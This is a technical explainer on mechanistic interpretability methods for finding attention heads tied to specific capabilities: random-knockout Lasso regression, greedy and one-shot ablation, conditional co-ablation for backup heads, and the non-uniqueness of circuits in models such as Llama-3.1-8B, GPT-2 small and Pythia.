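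### Four ways to search

In *one-shot ranking*, the researcher removes each head by itself and selects the few whose removal does the most damage. In *greedy removal*, the researcher removes the most damaging head, retests the others with it gone, removes the one that adds the most damage, and repeats. *Regression on random subsets* involves removing a different random set of many heads each time and estimating each head's share of the damage from all the results. In *conditional removal*, the researcher removes heads already known to matter and looks for others whose effect then grows.

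| Search | Tests to find five heads among 1,024 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | 1,024 | Heads that matter together also matter alone |
| Greedy removal | About 5,120 | At every step, some missing head does visible damage |
| Regression on random subsets | A few hundred | Few heads matter, and their effects add |
| Conditional removal | About 2,000 | The researcher already knows part of the set |

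Suppose removing head A lowers the margin by 1.0, removing B lowers it by 0.1 and removing C lowers it by 0.5. B is a backup for A, so removing both lowers the margin by 3.0, while the effects of A and C add up to 1.5. A one-shot search for two heads returns A and C. A greedy search starts with A and then picks B, because removing B as well lowers the margin by another 2.0. But if A and B could each fully replace the other, removing either one alone would do nothing. The greedy search would then start with C, and removing either A or B next would not lower the margin further.

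Researchers usually use only the damage to a single task in these searches, so the results can include heads that are necessary for every task. To find topic-specific heads, they can subtract the damage on control prompts at every step and search for the largest difference. This roughly doubles the computation.

### Random knockouts and a sparse linear fit

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* uses regression to look for heads that serve mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing. Compressed sensing is a technique from signal processing for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its values are zero. Here the signal is the list of how much each head matters. For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, the search works like this:

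1. Take 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.
2. Draw 100 random sets, each with about 2% of the heads, so that every head is in about two sets.
3. For each set, replace the outputs of its heads with zeros and record the model's accuracy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing.
5. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.
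6. Zero those five heads and measure accuracy on the full test sets.

The linear model is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head in place, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ removed head $j$ and 0 if not, and $x_j$ is the change that removing head $j$ causes. Interactions between heads go into $\varepsilon_i$ along with the measurement error, so the fit treats them as noise.

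One hundred runs can't determine 1,024 coefficients, because many different combinations would fit the results equally well. The researchers therefore used the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

where $M$ is the number of runs. The penalty $\lambda$ sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero. If only $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects add, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log(N/k)$, which is about 27 times a constant for five heads among 1,024.

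Zeroing the five selected heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points on average, from 78.5%, and accuracy on four general tests by about 1 point. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points. Removing only head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 lowered it by about 35 points, most of the drop seen with all five selected heads. Earlier work on arithmetic found that these two heads tend to attend to the two numbers in a calculation, which plausibly explains their role.

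*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* also compares the regression with greedy removal and one-shot ranking. The table shows how many points each score fell after the five heads that each search selected in Llama-3.1-8B were removed. The last row comes from the paper's main results, which average over several searches.

| Search | Tests | GSM8K | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
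|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| One-shot ranking | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Regression, the run used in the comparison | 100 to 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |
| Regression, average of several searches | 100 to 200 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |

The comparison favors the regression, because on all four tasks the run chosen for it did more damage than the average search. The number of tests also excludes tuning. The paper recommends trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with three different removal rates and keeping the combination that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage. Run separately, those nine searches take 1,800 tests, more than a one-shot ranking. The regression still needs few tests once good settings are known.

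The searches often disagreed about which heads to select. On average, the regression's top five contained a third of the one-shot ranking's top five with 100 runs, and about half with 300. Its top ten never contained more than 27% of the one-shot top ten. Random guessing would match about 1% at most, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but mainly on the two strong heads. In the regression run used for the comparison, one of those two ranked only fourth, behind two heads that no other search on GSM8K had selected. Removing that run's top five heads one after another lowered the score by 28.1 points, then by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8. If the heads' effects were additive and the ranking were right, each removal should have lowered the score by less than the one before.

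The loss on general tests was small partly because the researchers manually filtered out a few "universal" heads that the search returned but that many tasks need. Zeroing one of these, head 29 in layer 1, lowered the average mathematics score by 81.3 points and the general test score by 37.9, and often made the model repeat one sentence of its reasoning over and over. Most of this filtering would be unnecessary if the search maximized the difference between damage to the topic and damage to the controls.

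### Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Solving school mathematics problems is a skill, and a search for medical heads concerns knowledge. The study's closest test of knowledge used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads did very little:

| Subject | Accuracy before | Change after removing five heads | Change on general tests |
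|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 72.5% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Chemistry | 53.2% | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 45.9% | −2.6 | −0.9 |

The five "biology" heads mattered less for biology than for the general tests. None of the other searches found a set whose removal did large damage either. Greedy removal, one-shot ranking and two versions of the regression all selected the same two strong heads on GSM8K, but no head appeared in all four of their lists for biology, which suggests that there was little for this kind of search to find. One head in the last layer appeared in three of the biology lists, but searches for cybersecurity and arithmetic also selected it, so it probably has little to do with biology.

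*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes this as weak localisation. The knowledge could be spread over many heads or stored mainly in MLPs, or backups could be hiding the heads that supply it. These results don't favour any of these explanations over the others.

Smaller models gave a far more dramatic result that had a different cause. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing a single head in the first layer had these effects:

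| Test | Accuracy before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5% | −41.1 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1% | −20.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7% | −15.1 |
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 60.4% | −36.7 |
| ARC Challenge, school science questions | 46.4% | +0.4 |
| GSM8K | 65.7% | −1.3 |

The effect was not specific to biology, because accuracy on MMLU also fell to the level of guessing, whatever the subject. Anyone who tested only biology, school science and mathematics would think they had found a biology head. A single head in Llama-3.2-1B had a similar pattern of effects.

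The researchers call these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads. That name may still overstate their connection to knowledge, because ARC also consists of multiple-choice science questions. In the usual set-up, a model picks a lettered option on MMLU and WMDP, whereas the ARC score compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. The heads may therefore help the model pick a letter, like the "Correct Letter" heads in Chinchilla. The researchers also suggest that heads for specific knowledge may emerge only in larger models, but the 8-billion-parameter model provides only weak evidence for this, as no subject's score fell by more than 3.2 points.

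### What a linear fit makes of backups

Treating interactions as noise works when the important heads act separately. It fails when they back each other up. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the model to answer medical questions, and removing both lowers accuracy by $J$. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when a run removes the respective head and 0 when it doesn't, so that the damage in each run is $Jab$. If each run removes each head independently with probability $p$, the best-fitting damage coefficient for either head is

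$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Jab,\, a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = \frac{J(p^2 - p^3)}{p(1-p)} = pJ$$

The coefficient is the average damage from removing one head. That damage is $J$ if the other head is also missing, which happens with probability $p$, and zero otherwise. At the 2% removal rate used for GSM8K, three pairs of heads with the same joint damage of 40 points would get very different coefficients:

| Case | Coefficient for each head | With $p = 0.02$ and $J = 40$ |
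|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | $pJ$ | 0.8 |
| The heads add equally | $J/2$ | 20 |
| The model needs both | $(1-p)J$ | 39.2 |

If any one of three heads suffices, the coefficient falls to $p^2J$, or 0.016 points.

The figure of 0.8 assumes unlimited runs. Each run has a 1 in 2,500 chance of removing both heads, so a search with 100 runs has a 96% chance of never removing both. Getting a 95% chance of removing both at least once would take about 7,500 runs. Raising $p$ to 10% reduces this to about 300 runs, but each run would then remove around 100 heads, and the damage to everything else would obscure the effect of any two. The researchers tried rates of up to 10% and settled on between 1% and 5%. A near-zero coefficient at those rates is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't matter, and redundancy could still explain the weak result on biology.

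ProxySPEX, a related algorithm, also estimates interactions. In principle, it can give a pair of redundant heads a separate term if some runs remove both. This is difficult because 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, each a possible term.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compares ProxySPEX with the linear fit on GSM8K. ProxySPEX used 500 tests to select five heads, and removing them lowered the score by 41.9 points. Removing the heads selected by the linear fit lowered it by 41.1 points with 300 tests and by 34.1 with 100. The linear fit also searched the whole model, whereas ProxySPEX searched only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16. The researchers conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose.

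That conclusion is reasonable for GSM8K but doesn't extend to redundant heads. Removing either of the two strong mathematics heads alone does visible damage, so a method can find them without modelling interactions. ProxySPEX also had far fewer tests than the 5,000 per three layers its developers used. A more informative comparison would use a task with known backup heads, such as indirect object identification (IOI).

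### Searching around a known set

Random removals rarely hit a head and its backup together. Gong and colleagues get around this by always removing a known set of heads first. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ranks every other head $u$ by how much its effect grows once the known set $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the vector of logit changes from removing $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the same vector when $S$ has already been removed. The function $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. For small changes, $\mathcal{E}$ is about twice the KL divergence. Like KL divergence, it can be computed without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't distinguish a head that has become more helpful from one that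 has become more harmful, and either can score highly.

Gong and colleagues proved that single-head scores from the intact model can miss a perfectly dormant backup head, because it can look exactly like a head connected to nothing. The subtraction exposes even this backup, because once the primary head is gone, removing the backup changes the logits, unlike removing the disconnected head.

The growth also includes interactions of every order. For any measure of damage $D$, with $I$ as the interaction term,

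$$D(S \cup \{u\}) - D(S) - D(u) = \sum_{\varnothing \ne R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

Gong and colleagues prove the same identity for whole vectors of logit changes. If $S$ is the three name movers from the IOI task, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Two tests per candidate give the total without measuring each term separately. However, terms with opposite signs can cancel, and the total doesn't show which name mover a head backs up.

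To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small and checked where the eight documented backup heads fell in the ranking. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
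| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The first row depends on the replacement. With averages instead of zeros, removing each head alone scores 0.753 and conditional co-ablation 0.974.

Some measurements in the intact model do better than the gradient-based scores. Ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output tracks that of the name movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gives 0.96. Neither result contradicts the proof, because the first method compares heads with each other and the second requires knowing where the answer is in the prompt. Comparing output strength takes little compute and doesn't need the answer to appear in the prompt, so it could be a first step in a search for medical backups.

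Gong and colleagues tested whether the result depended on removing the right heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in how much damage removing them did and in how far it moved the output. When they removed the 16 best matches instead, the average ROC-AUC for recovering the backups was only 0.40. The method therefore detects something specific to the name movers, not just the effects of disturbing the model.

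An ROC-AUC of 0.941 can still make the method look better than it is, because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. Four of those eight were in the method's top eight. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with this top eight, then compared the resulting margin with the one left by removing the documented backups instead. The two margins differed by an average of 0.99 logits. With eight random heads, the difference was 1.24, so the selected heads were only a moderately better substitute. However, some of the other four heads in the top eight may be real backups missing from the original list.

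The advantage is also less clear on other models. Gong and colleagues started from four induction heads in each of eight models and added the ten highest-scoring heads. Removing these did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, but it did more damage than removing heads chosen by a one-shot ranking in only five of the eight, and in one of those five the difference was negligible. Induction heads may be a poor test, since they don't seem to have many backups.

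The main obstacle to using this method for medicine is that it requires a starting set of heads. The set doesn't have to be complete, since a single name mover was enough for an ROC-AUC of 0.94, but unrelated heads make the results worse. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A list of five heads from a noisy regression could easily contain more unrelated heads than relevant ones, so it would need checking before use as a starting set.

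### Different circuits for the same task

Finding a set of heads that works doesn't show that it is the only one. Suppose 20 heads each add 0.5 to a score, and the model answers correctly whenever the score exceeds 2.5. Any six of the heads are then enough, which gives 38,760 possible sets, and many pairs of these sets have no head in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if contributions roughly add and a correct answer has some margin, a large model will contain many different circuits that give the same answers.

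They also found such circuits in GPT-2 small, where each circuit is a subset of the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components. An optimisation procedure switches each connection on or off to minimise a weighted sum of four penalties. These favour circuits that do the task, use few connections, leave the remaining connections unable to do the task, and avoid connections from circuits found earlier. All connections outside the circuit carry zeros.

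On the IOI task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections used by either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap between two successful circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. Other search methods were unstable too. The circuits found by ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, depended on the order in which it visited the heads, and those found by a gradient-based method changed when the prompts used different names.

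Chen and colleagues' results suggest that circuits for IOI share a common core, although they conclude that none exists. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 of the circuits they found, whereas 20 unrelated random sets of the same size as those circuits would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. With everything else zeroed, the 11 connections gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7%.

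Those three connections lead from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. This is the copy-suppressing head, which usually lowers the right name's margin in the full model. It probably succeeds in isolation because, with nothing feeding its queries and keys, it attends equally to every token and so suppresses the repeated name more than the name that appears once. A circuit can therefore give the right answers by a route that the full model doesn't rely on, so accuracy in isolation is a poor test of what the model normally does.

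The test was lenient, since a circuit only had to rank one of two names above the other. When Chen and colleagues used another method, Edge Pruning, and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the smallest overlap between two circuits rose from 6.4% to 34.0%. Without the three connections, they found no circuit for the full task with more than 80% accuracy. They found one only when they separated prompts by the order of the names. But the right name is then always in the same place, so a circuit could pick it by position.

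Two circuits can also share few connections but many heads. If one circuit uses the connection from head A to head B and another uses the connection from A to C, they share no connections but both depend on A. A thousand connections could involve nearly all of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Chen and colleagues' results therefore leave open whether a model has several separate sets of heads for one task.

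In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret similar variation differently. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and must continue it. They grouped the prompts by how common their tokens were, from rare to common, and searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

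The circuits for different groups had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. This suggests that the models did not handle rare and common tokens separately. In every model except the smallest, connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between groups supported the same conclusion. Repeated searches within one group also returned different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself. The method did detect real differences in small models that used separate components for two different rules.

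Bayat Makou and colleagues call the misleading pattern "phantom specialisation", and a search for topic heads could easily produce it. Suppose a search on medical questions and a search on legal questions return different heads. Before attributing the difference to the topic, a researcher should repeat the medical search with new questions. If the two medical searches differ as much as the medical and legal searches do, the original difference is not evidence that the heads are topic-specific. The researcher should also remove each set in turn and test the model on both topics, since removing either set may harm performance on both equally.

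By this standard, only part of the mathematics result from Llama-3.1-8B is firm. All four searches on GSM8K and all three on separate arithmetic problems selected the same two heads, but the other selected heads mostly changed from search to search.

### Testing a claimed set

A set of heads claimed to carry medical knowledge should first be tested by removing all of them together, with random sets from the same layers as a comparison. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows why removing smaller groups separately isn't enough. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads with the attention pattern of name movers raised accuracy on IOI by 7 points. Removing a group of S-inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name, lowered it by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, about twice the 26 expected from adding the separate effects, and made the model prefer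 the wrong name on average. The first result alone would have suggested leaving out the five heads, even though removing them lowers accuracy when the S-inhibition heads are also removed.

Xu also gives an example of why the comparison heads should come from the same layers as the heads being tested. In OLMo 1B, another open model, removing five heads lowered accuracy by 81 points on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. These heads were in the earliest layers. Removing random heads from those layers lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points (standard deviation 18.1 over ten draws), so most of the 81-point drop was general disruption.

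*Held-out topic prompts* should test new facts from other sources, because rewording the questions used in the search would only show that the model needs the set for those particular facts. The mathematics heads passed a comparable test, in which those selected on arithmetic problems lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points, almost as much as those selected on GSM8K itself. If a medical set matters only for the facts used to find it, its heads may store or retrieve those facts rather than medical knowledge in general.

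Control questions on other subjects should have the same lettered options. Asking the medical questions without options is also useful. The head in Llama-3.2-3B would probably have failed both tests, since it mattered for lettered questions on any subject.

The researcher can test whether the set restores the right answers by denoising the whole set at once and comparing the result with that of random sets from the same layers. Removing most of the other heads is a much harsher test, because it also removes heads that read the question. The mathematics heads did poorly on that test in preliminary experiments, so although they were necessary for GSM8K, they didn't form a working circuit by themselves.

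A set of heads can restore the answer without including the backups, so Gong and colleagues checked for missing heads with a completeness test adapted from Wang and colleagues' work on IOI. They removed the name movers from both the full model and a proposed circuit, and compared how much the margin fell in each. When the circuit lacked the backups, the two drops differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads that ranked highest under conditional co-ablation reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced it to 0.18, even though only one of those was a documented backup. A small difference therefore doesn't confirm that a set contains the right heads, though a large one is good evidence that the set is incomplete.
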